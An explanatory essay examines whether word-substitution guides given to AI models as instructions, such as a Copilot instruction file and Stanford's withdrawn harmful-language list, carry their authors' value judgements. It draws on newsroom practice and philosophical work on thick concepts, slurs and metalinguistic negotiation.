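# Can a list of words to avoid specify how an AI model writes without passing on its authors' values?

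## What a word-substitution guide is and how it becomes a model's instructions

A word-substitution guide lists words to avoid and gives a replacement for each, often with a reason. Organisations first wrote such guides for people such as editors, technical writers and programmers choosing names in code. Some now also give them to AI language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, as instructions on how to write. A list is appealing because anyone can read it, whereas outsiders cannot follow how a model picks up its habits of wording in training. The worry is that a list of biased words reflects somebody's judgements about which words are biased, and that a model following it will apply those judgements to everything it writes.

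### Guides and their entries

Technology firms, universities, professional and standards bodies, and newsrooms all produce guides of this kind. The University of Washington's *IT Inclusive Language Guide*, last updated in June 2025, is a full example. The university's IT department wrote it with input from dozens of staff and an advisory committee, and expects people to use it when auditing websites, documentation and software. One table covers IT terms, and a second covers general vocabulary, sorted under race and religion, disability, age, and gender and sexual orientation. The department also supplies sample emails that staff can send to vendors whose products contain a listed word.

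Each line of such a guide, called an entry, gives the flagged word, its replacement, and any reason or condition attached. Not every entry concerns bias. Newsroom stylebooks use the same form for house style. Marissa Horn, a product manager at the legal news service Bloomberg Law, describes one such rule from its stylebook in *Bloomberg Law Testing AI-Powered Stylebook Assistant* (2024), an article from ASBPE, a society of business editors.

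| Flagged wording | Replacement | Reason or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| sanity check | quick check, confidence check, coherence check, gut check | The phrase is "ableist": it implies that people with mental illnesses are inferior | University of Washington |
| master | main, primary, source, leader and others | Replace it where it recalls the pairing "master/slave"; keep it in "Master's degree" or "a master at chess" | University of Washington |
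| "Big Four firms", in quotation marks | the Big Four firms, without them | Applies when the phrase means Deloitte, Ernst and Young, KPMG and PwC | ASBPE |

Rules about race or disability have the same form as rules about quotation marks, so any method of giving a model one kind works just as easily for the other.

### From guide to prompt

A deployed model is an AI language model that the public or an organisation's staff use. The company that trained the model often lets another organisation, called the operator, build a product on it and write its standing instructions. The model receives these instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. They are usually ordinary prose, so the operator can paste a word list into them. The list then serves as a specification, a written statement of how the model should behave that people can check its output against.

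In one simple case, the style and standards editor at the news site Vox built a custom version of ChatGPT around the newsroom's own guidance, according to OpenAI's *Vox gives every journalist a first stop for style and standards questions* (2026). Reporters had kept asking copy editors the same questions because the answers were scattered across long documents and old chat threads. Now they can ask the bot questions such as "Is this term okay?" or find out what language Vox prefers when writing about identity, violence or misinformation.

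The editor instructed the bot to follow Vox's own documents first and to apply Associated Press style only where Vox has no rule. The bot should cite the guidance behind each answer, and if the documents contain no answer, it should say so and not make up a rule. It also has to decline requests to edit or fact-check whole stories, and it refers harder questions to the style team. Copy editors and fact-checkers tried the bot before launch, and the editor adjusted the instructions after their comments. OpenAI, which sells the product Vox used, gives no figures in its account for how often the bot's answers match the guide.

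Other newsrooms have the model look for breaches itself. Horn, writing for ASBPE in October 2024, reported that Bloomberg Law was developing a tool to check unpublished articles sentence by sentence, decide whether a style rule applied, and suggest an edit. The newsroom had more than 250 rules and planned to write and test a separate prompt for each. Henriksson (2026), in *How dmg media is building an AI ‘foundational layer’ for the newsroom*, describes a similar tool in daily use at the publisher of the Daily Mail. It compares drafts with an internal style guide and proposes changes, which a person must approve. A third of the newsroom uses it. Chris Clemo, the company's director of innovation, valued it for consistency across offices on three continents. The rules Clemo mentioned covered percentage symbols and when to spell out numbers.

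In all three newsrooms, the guide belongs to the people who follow it, and a named team maintains it. Word lists for programmers are often used by people further removed from their authors.

### The Copilot instruction file

GitHub, a Microsoft company, runs a site where programmers store and share code in projects called repositories. Its AI assistant, Copilot, writes and reviews code. A team can steer Copilot with an instruction file, a text file in the repository that Copilot reads along with each request. GitHub also hosts Awesome Copilot, a collection of ready-made instruction files that programmers can install with a click. In a walkthrough of the collection, Microsoft (2025) shows Copilot adding an instruction file to the prompt, building a web page, and then listing the conventions it had followed.

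On 6 October 2025 a contributor named Keith Oak submitted three files to this collection, one of which is a word-substitution guide, *Inclusive Language and Bias Awareness* (Oak, 2025). It covers code, comments, variable names, documentation, the notes that programmers attach to their changes, and the text that the software's users see. Many of its entries resemble the university's. "Whitelist/blacklist" becomes "allowlist/denylist", "master/slave" becomes "primary/replica" or one of three other pairs, "grandfathered in" becomes "legacy exception", "sanity check" becomes "validation check", "guys" becomes "people" or "folks", and "manpower" becomes "staff". The guide also asks for person-first wording, which names the person before the characteristic ("person with disability"), instead of identity-first wording ("disabled person").

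Other entries go well beyond biased language. Oak lists "kill the process" as violent language and prefers "terminate the process". It lists "Click here" under ableist language and recommends "Select this option" because it suits people who use screen readers. "You entered an invalid email" blames the user, so Oak prefers a message saying that the software does not recognise the format. Some instructions cover content as well as wording. Invented users should have names like Priya Patel and Amara Okafor, not only names like John Smith, and a list of holidays should include more than Christmas and New Year.

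Oak's file gives less explanation than the University of Washington's guide. The university gives each IT term a definition and a paragraph on its history or effect, while Oak mostly gives a heading ("Ableist language", "Gendered assumptions") and a pair of phrases, one to avoid and one to use. The file therefore tells a model which words to swap, but much less about why. Oak seems to have written for both programmers and their assistant, since some passages make sense only for human readers, such as the advice to train colleagues and a closing checklist item about whether "I" am proud to have my name associated with this language.

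Oak's *Inclusive Language and Bias Awareness* ends with links to further guidance, including Microsoft's advice on bias-free communication, Google's on inclusive documentation, Salesforce's inclusive language guidelines, and an independent site called the Conscious Style Guide. It also links to the Inclusive Naming Initiative and to terminology projects at the Linux Foundation and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. These links may have little effect on Copilot. GitHub warns that instructions to consult external resources can cause problems in large and varied projects, so most of the guide's effect probably comes from the entries Oak typed out.

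None of this is GitHub policy. Awesome Copilot's *Instructions*, the collection's public page, describes the library as "community-built" and invites anyone to submit a file. The maintainers most likely never accepted this one, though they could have accepted it and removed it later. In the discussion of the submission, which Oak made under the account name keith-oak, a reviewer asked for the removal of a change to the collection's rules for contributors, and as of later that month the discussion showed no sign of acceptance. In August 2026, Awesome Copilot's *Custom Instructions*, the collection's alphabetical index, listed nothing between "HTML CSS Style Color Guide" and "Java 11 to Java 17 Upgrade Guide", where a title beginning "Inclusive" would fall. The full text survives in a third party's copy of the collection. Oak reported testing the file with Copilot but gave no results, and how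 many projects have used it is unknown. The file is useful as an example because it has the same form as any word list a team might give a coding assistant.

The instruction file has a short header with a field called "applyTo", which limits the instructions to files whose location matches a given pattern. A team might use the field to restrict a rule to one programming language. Oak set it to two asterisks, which match every file in the project.

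According to GitHub's website, Copilot follows standing instructions in order of priority, with an individual's personal instructions first, the repository's second and the organisation's last. Within a repository, files with an "applyTo" pattern outrank the general instruction file. A team that installed Oak's list in its repository would therefore have placed it above any organisation-wide wording policy set by their employer, but below the preferences of each programmer who uses the chat. Someone who writes "disabled person" as a matter of principle could put that in their personal instructions, which under these rules should override the list.

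Copilot may not follow the ranking strictly, because it receives all the relevant instructions together, including the lower-ranked ones. GitHub advises users to avoid conflicting instructions where possible and cautions that Copilot may not follow the same instructions in exactly the same way each time. It also says instructions work best as short, self-contained statements, while Oak's file is 14 kilobytes, or several printed pages. Operators have several technical ways to make a model follow a word list more strictly.

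Oak anticipated at least one objection, that inclusive language is about being "politically correct." The file's conclusion says it is about being "professional, respectful, and welcoming to all people" who use or contribute to the software. Elsewhere Oak asks for "neutral and professional language" as the default. This will seem unremarkable to readers who already agree with the entries, but those who think "manpower" is a perfectly professional word will notice that the conclusion treats the guide's preferred language as professional by definition. A model with the file in its prompt gets only Oak's side of that disagreement.

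### What "without importing values" could mean

Whether a list like Oak's passes on its author's values depends on what counts as a value commitment. Here it means a judgement about what is good, fair or harmful that a reasonable person could reject without making a factual mistake. The University of Washington traces "grandfather clause" to the American South of the 1890s, where such clauses helped to keep Black citizens from voting. Documents can confirm or refute that historical claim. But the judgement that a company should therefore not speak of "grandfathering" customers on an old data plan is a value commitment, because someone could accept the history and still see no harm in the phrase.

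A strict standard would require the list to contain no value commitments. Henriksson's example of a rule about percentage symbols meets this standard, or comes close. The university's entry on "sanity check" does not, and one such entry is enough to make a whole list fail.

A more lenient standard would accept value commitments as long as the authors declare them. The university's guide does well by this standard because its first paragraph ties its choices to the institution's commitment to diversity, equity and inclusion. Oak's file is harder to judge. In a note submitted with the file, Oak wrote of upholding "societal values" and named Microsoft's six principles for responsible AI, including fairness and inclusiveness. But programmers who install the file don't get that note. The text they get calls for respect and inclusion, but also presents its choices as neutral and professional.

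One could also allow only values that nearly everyone shares. Very few people would defend an ethnic slur in an error message, so a list confined to such cases would pass on values that hardly anyone minds. Surveys can help show whether people do agree. Somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough and whose agreement counts: all adults, the readers of the text, or the people the word describes.

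The same list can meet one of these three standards and fail another, and people arguing about "neutral" wording often switch between them. Someone who defends a guide as openly inclusive is claiming that it declares its values. A critic who replies that it is not neutral usually wants a guide with no value commitments at all, and both can be right.

A separate question is whether publishing the list makes the model's wording transparent, meaning both open and predictable. The wording is open if outsiders can read the model's instructions, and predictable if they can then tell in advance which words the model will choose. Openness does not depend on the values in the list. The Daily Mail's rule on percentage symbols involves no contested judgement but is in an internal guide that outsiders cannot read, while the University of Washington has published a guide full of contested judgements.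 Predictability is harder to achieve than openness. Even if a project publishes Oak's file in full, Copilot may behave somewhat differently on different days, according to GitHub.

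## The judgements made in writing a single entry

Anyone who adds an entry to a word-substitution guide makes six decisions: which words to consider, what is wrong with the word, which replacement to offer, where the rule applies, how binding it is, and who may change it. Facts can settle part of each decision, but when the entry concerns bias, each also requires a value judgement, and most guides record only the result.

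### Four entries and six decisions

The table below shows these decisions for four entries. The entry for "whitelist", a list of things that a computer system lets through, comes from the Inclusive Naming Initiative, a group of technology organisations that agree on replacement terms. The entry for "sanity check" comes from Keith Oak's instruction file for Copilot, *Inclusive Language and Bias Awareness*.

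Some software teams' lists replace "citizen" with "resident". The other details of that entry in the table come from *Inclusive language* by 18F, a former US government technology team. 18F had the same objection to "citizen" but preferred "people" or "the public". "American" comes from Stanford University's *Elimination of Harmful Language Initiative*, a list that the university took down in January 2023.

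| Decision | "whitelist" to "allowlist" | "sanity check" to "validation check" | "citizen" to "resident" | "American" to "US citizen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | Inclusive Naming Initiative | *Inclusive Language and Bias Awareness* | 18F, except for the replacement | Stanford University |
| Why consider the word? | Common software term | Common term among programmers | Government services also serve non-citizens | Everyday word, on a list that began with IT terms |
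| What is wrong with it? | Treats white as good and black as bad | "Ableist", with no further reason | Leaves out people who live in the country without citizenship | Implies that the US is the most important country in the Americas |
| What else could replace it? | "allowedNouns" | "verification check", "confidence check" | "people", "the public" | Nothing else offered |
| Where does the rule apply? | Software that permits or denies listed items | Every file in the project | Everywhere except where citizenship matters, such as voting | Stanford's websites and code |
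| How binding is it? | "Replace immediately" | A term "to reconsider" | "Avoid" | "Consider using" |
| Who may change it? | The initiative, by consensus | Anyone who can edit the project's copy | Current and former federal employees, on an unofficial site | University IT staff, who took suggestions through a form |

An organisation can count how often a word appears in its documents, or ask its staff which words bother them, but it still has to decide what kinds of harm to look for. Authors often borrow from older lists. The Inclusive Naming Initiative took some of its first words from its members' internal guidelines. Stanford's authors credited sources including a list from Brandeis University, Wikipedia's list of ethnic slurs and a file of profanities.

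Because of this borrowing, agreement between guides is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, Stanford and the University of Washington both replace "red team" (the attackers in a cybersecurity exercise) with "cyber offense", "white team" with "cyber exercise cell" and "yellow team" with "DevSecOps team". Both cite the same University of Wisconsin–Madison blog post about the colours of cybersecurity, so they probably did not arrive at these replacements independently.

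Historical research can show where a word came from, and surveys can show who minds it now. Stanford's list includes some phrases even though their history is doubtful. It includes "rule of thumb" because of a supposed British law on wife-beating, while noting that no written record of the law exists, and "call a spade a spade" while noting that it comes from Greek literature. Its authors evidently thought a bad association was reason enough. Someone could accept the same facts and reply that people should correct a false story about a phrase and keep using the phrase.

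Authors also need a policy for doubtful cases. Apple advises writers who suspect that a term is questionable to choose another, because another usually works just as well. The Inclusive Naming Initiative instead keeps a "no change" list of words that its reviewers examined and cleared. Writers lose little by following Apple's policy if the other word does work as well, which is partly a factual question. But the policy also gives a suspicion of harm more weight than the preferences of people who like the word.

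Whether a replacement means the same thing as the original term is a factual question that technical staff can often answer. The University of Washington describes a sanity check as a simple test that a new version of a program must pass before testers spend more time on it. "Validation" often means checking data against set rules, as it does in Oak's own code examples, so "validation check" may suggest something more formal. Google's *Write inclusive documentation* avoids the problem by rewriting the sentence. A "final sanity-check" becomes a final check "for completeness and clarity", which tells the reader what to check.

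Replacements can be as contested as the words they replace. Stanford's list suggested "Latinx" in place of "Hispanic". But Queens College in New York publishes a list from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, with "Latinx" as a word to avoid and "Latino", "Latina" or "Latine" as the preferred terms.

Facts about software can limit where a rule applies. If a command is called "whitelist", readers have to type that word, and Google's *Word list* allows writers to use it when referring directly to the command. But facts cannot settle whether an IT department should also advise on everyday speech. Stanford's list included "long time no see" and "hip hip hooray", although its authors wrote that they were not trying to cover all informal uses of language.

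Some guides grade their entries by how binding they are, and these grades depend on more than harm. The Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Language recommendation lists* can put a word in the top tier because it is severe, because developers agree on a replacement, or because it is easy to remove. An equally severe word can be in the second tier because it is built into technical standards. Google gives "slave" and "via" the same label, "Don't use", because the label covers unclear words as well as offensive ones.

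The remaining decision is who may change an entry. Formal rules can answer this, but whether the people a word describes should have a special say is a value commitment. The Inclusive Naming Initiative counts review by underrepresented minority groups and outside consultants as one route into its second tier. It also consults the public. In August 2021, Horgan asked a mailing list for final comments on the plan to introduce tiers, which had been open for comment for almost a month (*Tiered word list proposal*, 2021). Stanford's suggestion form required a university login, though outsiders could contact the authors.

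### When the replacement describes different people

"Allowlist" and "whitelist" refer to the same lists, but replacing "citizen" or "American" can change who is meant, as with a Canadian who lives in Seattle without US citizenship or a US citizen who lives in Berlin.

| Wording | Canadian living in Seattle | US citizen living in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | Yes |
| US resident | Yes | No |
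| people in the US | Yes | No |

A writer who uses "citizen" on a web page about joining a Seattle library probably means "resident". On a page about voting in federal elections, "resident" would be a mistake, and 18F kept "citizens" for that use. A model that replaced "citizen" with "resident" everywhere could tell people that they qualify for something when they do not.

"American" is harder to replace because people use it in several ways. It can mean a citizen, someone who has made a life in the United States, or anyone from the Americas. Stanford's replacement, "US citizen", fits only the first meaning. Google reserves "American" for the Americas and recommends "people in the US" instead, which covers a Canadian living in Seattle but not a US citizen living in Berlin. A sentence about Americans would therefore describe a different group depending on which entry the writer followed.

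Stanford's list also gave "person who has immigrated" or "non-citizen" as replacements for "immigrant", but an immigrant can become a US citizen. For "thug" it gave "suspect or criminal", though a suspect may be innocent. A reader can spot these problems without deciding whether the original words are biased.

### The Stanford initiative

Randy Livingston, Stanford's vice president for business affairs, told the Faculty Senate that the university's list grew out of concern about IT terms such as "master-slave relationship", according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate weighs speech initiatives, academic freedom* (2023). After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, staff told his organisation that such terms made them feel less included. His staff tried different wording in some of their own code and websites, then shared the idea with other IT leaders at the university.

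The initiative's sponsors were the CIO Council, made up of IT leaders from across Stanford, and People of Color in Technology, a staff group. They had promised it in a joint statement of solidarity in December 2020. The initiative's stated goal was to eliminate many forms of racist, violent and biased language from Stanford's websites and code over several years. According to a footnote, this might not be possible, but elimination was "a goal to strive for".

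The website went public in May 2022. The columnist Pamela Paul, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Pamela Paul’s funny (and trenchant) op-ed on campus free speech* (2023), counted 161 words and phrases on it. The authors sorted them into ten categories. Seven dealt with disability, age, gender, colonialism, cultural appropriation, institutionalised racism and violent imagery. The other three were for imprecise language, labels to be replaced with person-first wording, and terms that fitted nowhere else. Nearly every entry had a suggested alternative and a short explanation. The authors added that a person's own wishes about how to be addressed overrode these suggestions.

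They also declined to rank the words, writing that they were "not attempting to assign levels of harm". As a result, the category for imprecise language contained "half-breed", which they called a slur, alongside "American", "straight" and "user". Readers who thought some entries important and others silly could not tell whether the authors agreed.

The list attracted national attention in December. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board mocked entries including "American", "master" and "blind study", according to *University removes ‘Harmful Language’ list following backlash* (Cu, 2023) in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily. Elon Musk called the list "madness" on Twitter. Reason's *The Things We Can't Say* recounts that the Chicago Republican Party and The Stanford Review, an independent student paper, were among those who called it "Orwellian". Stanford hid the site from the public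 on 19 December, according to Cu, but the Journal had put a copy online.

Steve Gallagher, the university's chief information officer, responded on 20 December that the site was neither university policy nor a set of requirements, and that the word "American" was "absolutely welcomed" at Stanford. He promised to review the feedback and adjust the guide. On 4 January 2023 the university removed the site. Gallagher said that the sponsors had wanted to make people feel welcome, but that many had seen the work as doing the opposite.

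In a letter to the Stanford community that month, the university's president repeated that the site had never represented university policy and promised that nobody would use the group's work to censor speech (Tessier-Lavigne, 2023, *IT website in the news*). He described the staff involved as well-intentioned but agreed that their approach had "missed the mark".

### What the critics attacked

Much of the ridicule was about which words the authors had considered. The Journal's editorial, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *The Horrors of Trying to be Kind*, gave "American" and "immigrant" as early examples. Gallagher largely conceded this point. *Censorship at Stanford University*, from the Michigan college newspaper The Mirror News, reproduces the January statement, in which Gallagher said that the initiative was meant to address racist terms used in technology, such as "master" and "slave".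 Its scope later grew to "harmful language in technology", and Gallagher said this expansion was "at the heart of" the criticism.

Livingston told the Faculty Senate that managers "did not pay attention" from the time they gave the task to a working group until the site was published. But the project's growth in scope cannot explain all of the criticism, because the Journal also mocked "master", one of the words the project began with.

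Other critics disputed the reasons for particular entries. The authors objected to "hip hip hooray", writing that Germans used it as a rallying cry when hunting down Jews during the Holocaust. Josh Yuter, a New York rabbi, replied that the cheer dates from 19th-century England and that few people had heard of the connection, according to *Stanford University shuts down website that aimed to ‘eliminate harmful language’* (2023), by Georgetown University's Free Speech Project. The older origin does not disprove the later use, but a survey could test whether the phrase upsets anyone, which Yuter doubts. David Henderson and Charles Hooper criticised the reasoning more broadly, arguing that the authors failed to make proper distinctions or weigh drawbacks against benefits.

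Gallagher defended the entry on "American" by giving a different reason for it. The published explanation was that the word implies the US is the most important country in the Americas. Gallagher said the entry was meant to show that "US citizen" can be more precise in some cases. The entry's placement under "imprecise language" gives this some support. But "US citizen" is more precise only when the writer means citizenship, and nothing in the entry limited it to those cases.

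The replacements drew some criticism too. The writer in The Mirror News found "non-citizen" demeaning and doubted that "content note", Stanford's substitute for "trigger warning", would warn anybody.

Critics also treated the list as a ban. Paul wrote that the committee was trying to "ban" the words, and the Journal called the list an "index of forbidden words". The university could fairly reply that the column of alternatives was headed "Consider using". But the initiative's name included the word "elimination", and Gallagher told the senators that words like "eliminate" had been a mistake. Livingston admitted that the site seemed to apply more widely than its sponsors intended. Persis Drell, the provost, acknowledged that such lists can discourage people from speaking even when they are not mandatory.

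The faculty cared most about who had the authority to write the list. Anna Grzymala-Busse, a political scientist, said they wanted to know who was running such projects and under whose authority. Neither the president nor the provost had seen the list before it went viral. FIRE, a free-speech group outside the university, objected to steering adults away from words like "mailman" at all. In the senate, David Palumbo-Liu, a professor of comparative literature, defended lists in some situations, saying they helped in knowing how to address students. The senators postponed a vote on creating a committee to review the university's speech initiatives.

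### The same words in three current guides

Other organisations still publish entries much like Stanford's. Google's entry on "American" is firmer, with "Don't use" where Stanford had "Consider using". But Google presents it as a matter of precision, and its list covers only documentation for software developers. Writers may depart from the list if that serves their readers better. Gallagher thought the Stanford site would probably have escaped the uproar if it had simply offered "some nuances to language". Google's entry fits that view, although Stanford's prominence may also have contributed to the uproar.

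The University of Washington, Google and the Inclusive Naming Initiative agree on some familiar targets and disagree on others.

| Term | University of Washington | Google | Inclusive Naming Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| whitelist | Replace with "allow list" | Don't use; try "allowlist", "trustlist" or "safelist" | Replace with "allowlist" (top tier) |
| sanity check | Replace with "quick check" or similar | Don't use; try "quick check" or similar | Replace with "confidence check" or similar (second tier) |
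| black box | Replace, because it derives from a racist trope | Avoid for testing and monitoring; use a clearer term | No change |
| red team | Replace with "cyber offense" | No entry | No change |
| see (a web page) | Prefer "read", "visit" or similar | Acceptable | No entry |

All three reject "whitelist". The University of Washington and the Inclusive Naming Initiative's *Word List* both object to using white for good and black for bad, and the *Word List* adds that the meanings of colours vary between cultures.

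The University of Washington and the initiative's reviewers disagree about "black box", a term for a system whose inner workings are hidden. The university applies the same objection to it, while the reviewers reply that "black" here means opaque, not bad. The reviewers have the stronger factual argument, because the university's own definition also describes a lack of visibility. A reader could still want to avoid the phrase because they find the contrast of black and white unpleasant in itself, but the university gives a different reason.

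"See" is the clearest case of evidence affecting an entry. The University of Washington recommends avoiding it where a more accurate word is available, but acknowledges that it is not necessarily offensive. Google allows it because its own research found that language about sight is acceptable to "a wide range of readers". If that research is sound, it weakens the case for replacing the word, but Google still had to decide how widely a word must be accepted before allowing it.

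Deciding to allow a word can also require a value judgement. The initiative's reviewers considered "parent/child", which programmers use when one process or piece of data depends on another, because it describes an unequal relationship. They kept it because, in their view, children's dependence on their parents is natural and appropriate, and the relationship is not typically an abuse of power. Most people would probably agree, but the reviewers were still judging which kinds of authority are acceptable, as they did when they rejected "master/slave".

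## Whether a replacement can say the same thing as the word it replaces

An entry that flags a word for bias usually depends on the assumption that the word combines a description the writer needs with an attitude the writer can do without. If the two can be separated, the replacement can be a neutral counterpart, a word that refers to the same things as the loaded term without expressing its approval, disapproval or political side. If they can't, or if English has no word for the description alone, the replacement will change what the sentence claims. This can happen through oversight, as with "American" and "citizen", but some philosophers think it is unavoidable for many words.

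### Words that describe and judge at once

"Cruel" and "selfish" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which combine description and evaluation. Calling an act bad condemns it but gives almost no idea of what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that "selfish" is more informative because a selfish act must also involve putting oneself ahead of others in some way. Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He held that whether such a concept applies depends on how the world is, and that when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

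Suppose an editor wants to take the judgement out of "cruel". "Painful" won't do, because dentists cause pain without being cruel. "Knowingly causing pain" still covers the dentist. "Needlessly causing pain" is closer, but "needlessly" brings back a judgement about which reasons for causing pain are good enough.

John McDowell argued that an outsider could not predict which new acts a community would call "courageous" without trying to understand what its members admired. Which acts count as courageous depends on what the community values, so someone who ignores those values will go wrong when an unfamiliar case comes up. If the word consisted of a description with admiration added on top, the outsider could make the prediction by learning the description alone. Williams agreed with McDowell, and saw no reason to believe that "a descriptive equivalent will necessarily be available".

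Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, reply that this argument defeats only the simplest way of splitting a word into description and evaluation. The simple split works for "Kraut", which they analyse as "German" plus condemnation of Germans for being German. For other words, they suggest, the description limits which properties could count, and an evaluation determines which of them do. Calling a distribution of goods "just" means roughly that it is good, and that it has some properties, as a distribution, that make any distribution with those properties good. The definition doesn't name the properties, so an egalitarian and someone who wants to reward merit can disagree about what is just while using the same concept.

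Their analysis of "selfish" works in the same way. A strict impartialist calls it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for yourself over 11 for other people. Someone who thinks people may favour themselves somewhat uses the word only for worse cases, such as choosing 10 units over 1,000. Calling someone "courageous" also requires a value judgement, because a courageous person accepts a risk for the sake of something good enough to justify it.

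Elstein and Hurka accept McDowell's premise that nobody can work out what a word like "selfish" applies to without making some evaluations, so neither side expects to find a purely descriptive word that covers exactly the selfish acts. If Elstein and Hurka are right, a writer can still state the description and the evaluation separately, for example by reporting that a manager took the largest bonus and that the staff thought this was wrong. That wording is too long for a table of replacements, but it tells the reader who made the judgement.

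People who criticise a word have their own reason to hope that its description can be separated from its evaluation. Simon Blackburn gives the example of "cute", said of adult women. He thinks that men who use it admire an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and that we could not criticise this attitude unless we could describe the appearance without admiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the word might imply enough description for the critic to use, even if that description alone doesn't determine when the word applies.

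In *Objectionable Thick Concepts in Denials*, Pekka Väyrynen (2009) denies that the evaluation is part of the word's meaning. He starts with words that people refuse to use. Oscar Wilde was willing to call a certain story "disgusting" and "horrible", but said that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. Similarly, people who reject traditional sexual morality are unwilling to call an abstinent couple "chaste". They also hesitate to say that the couple isn't chaste, because that sounds like a claim about the couple's sex life. Even asking "Are they chaste?" seems to take approval of abstinence for granted. If that approval were part of what "chaste" literally means, a denial or a question should not commit the speaker to it.

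In a later book, *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, Väyrynen uses general rules of conversation to explain why "chaste" conveys approval. Everybody knows that people who say "chaste" mostly approve of sexual restraint, so listeners assume the speaker does too, even though that is not the point of the sentence.

The linguistic evidence is mixed. Someone can coherently complain that a carnival was fun but not lewd, and hope that it will be lewd next year, which suggests that "lewd" does not always condemn. But "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way" sounds wrong to most people. Brent Kyle argues in *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?* that many thick concepts, if not all, entail an evaluation. In an experiment described in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, participants found the evaluation in a word like "rude" harder to cancel than a conversational hint but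 easier to cancel than something the word entails, a result that fits neither position well.

If Väyrynen is right, a replacement for "chaste" could in principle keep all of its literal meaning, but in practice there may be no such replacement. Väyrynen's own attempt at the descriptive part, "signals dedication to not being sexually provocative", is only approximate. And if the attitude a word conveys comes from what people know about its users, a replacement can come to convey an attitude in the same way.

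### Slurs and their neutral counterparts

Slurs look like easier cases, because most seem to have an obvious neutral counterpart. Anderson and Lepore (2011) argue in *Slurring Words* that a slur means nothing more than its counterpart. On their account, slurs offend because people have banned them, and anyone who says one risks offending those who respect the ban.

They base this on examples of slurs in longer sentences. If someone says "Otto is a Kraut" and a listener replies "No, he's not", the listener has denied that Otto is German but has not rejected the insult. "Otto is not a Kraut" is offensive too. If Mary says, "Eric said that a Kraut ran for office", Mary is the one being offensive, since Eric may have said "German".

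Philosophers distinguish using a word to describe something from mentioning it, which means quoting or discussing the word itself. Slurs can offend even when people only mention them, which is why newsreaders say "the N-word" even when they are clearly quoting. A ban on the word explains why both using and mentioning it can offend, since the word occurs either way. A ban also doesn't have to change what the word means. Anderson and Lepore compare it to a king outlawing the language of a defeated enemy. People stop speaking the language, but its words keep their meanings.

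Anderson and Lepore write that "once relevant individuals declare a word a slur, it becomes one", and that these individuals are mostly members of the group concerned. Even a prominent member can fail to get a word banned. At the 1988 Democratic convention, Jesse Jackson proclaimed that people should stop using the word "black", but many African Americans had good associations with it, from phrases such as "Black Power", and the ban did not stick. If this account is right, a university IT department could hardly make a word offensive by listing it, although it could publicise a ban that already existed.

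Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, argues instead that the contempt is part of the slur's meaning. That meaning comes from the prejudice behind the word, and speakers don't need to know its details, just as people can talk about water without knowing any chemistry. Hom answers the point about denials by arguing that to understand "Otto is not a Kraut", a listener still has to sort people into a contemptuous category, and that the speaker seems to endorse this sorting.

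One objection is that slurs for the same group can differ greatly in force, although all of them would seem to mean something like "contemptible for belonging to this group". Hom replies that a theory of meaning has to ignore some of this detail, but his reply leaves the differences largely unexplained.

Lepore's view has changed since 2011. According to the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (2022), Lepore now traces a slur's offence to associations that its sound or spelling sets off. Hom's counterexample is that racists have used "Monday" as a code word for the N-word. The sound and spelling of "Monday" aren't offensive, so in this case the contempt must have come from somewhere else. The example also suggests that a replacement that looks harmless may not stay harmless.

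Both sides in this argument start from pairs like "Kraut" and "German". Foster (2023), in *Busting The Ghost Of Neutral Counterparts*, denies that the two words in such a pair apply to exactly the same people. Foster compares these pairs to "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", labels that overlap because people associate them with many of the same stereotypes. Many people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*, which had women in the leading roles, a chick flick, but presumably nobody called it a romantic comedy. Foster argues that slurs work similarly, and bigots often make exceptions for members of a group who don't fit the stereotype. Damirjian (2021), in *Rethinking Slurs*, also rejects the idea of neutral counterparts.

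Foster criticizes Timothy Williamson, among others, who held that "Boche", an old slur for Germans, applies to exactly the same people as "German" and also implies that Germans are cruel. The table applies these views to an editor who changes "Kraut" to "German".

| Account | What "Kraut" means | What the change does |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Lepore | German | Keeps the meaning and stops breaking a ban |
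| Williamson | German, with an added slight on Germans | Keeps the claim and removes the slight |
| Hom | Contemptible for being German | Turns a claim that is true of nobody into one that is true of Germans |
| Foster | Someone who fits certain stereotypes about Germans | May change who the sentence is about |

This matters little to a writer who only wants to say that Otto is German, but it matters more when an editor or a program changes somebody else's words. If a witness statement records that a man shouted a slur and the edited version has him shouting "German", readers no longer learn that he was abusive, whichever account of the slur's meaning is right.

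### Arguments about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* that two people can use a word with different meanings and still disagree, because they may be arguing about how people ought to use it. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. They therefore reject an inference philosophers have often made, that two people who genuinely disagree about whether something is good must mean the same thing by "good". Suppose two people know exactly what an interrogator did to a prisoner, and only one of them calls it torture. They may agree on every fact and still have a serious dispute, because so much depends on what people count as torture.

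This applies to the reasons in word-substitution guides as well as to the words they flag. "Ableist", the objection to "sanity check", both describes and condemns. If two colleagues agree on every fact about the phrase but disagree about whether it is ableist, they are negotiating how widely to apply a word of condemnation. In a guide like Oak's, which gives no further reason, that question has already been settled, and readers can't see how it was settled.

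Not everyone accepts the account. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that metalinguistic negotiation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a real dispute about values. For example, colleagues who argue about "sanity check" may be arguing about what they owe to people with mental illnesses, and agreeing on a definition of "ableist" would not end that argument. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words, but thinks the account gets the justification backwards by having speakers use a word's existing social role to settle its best use.

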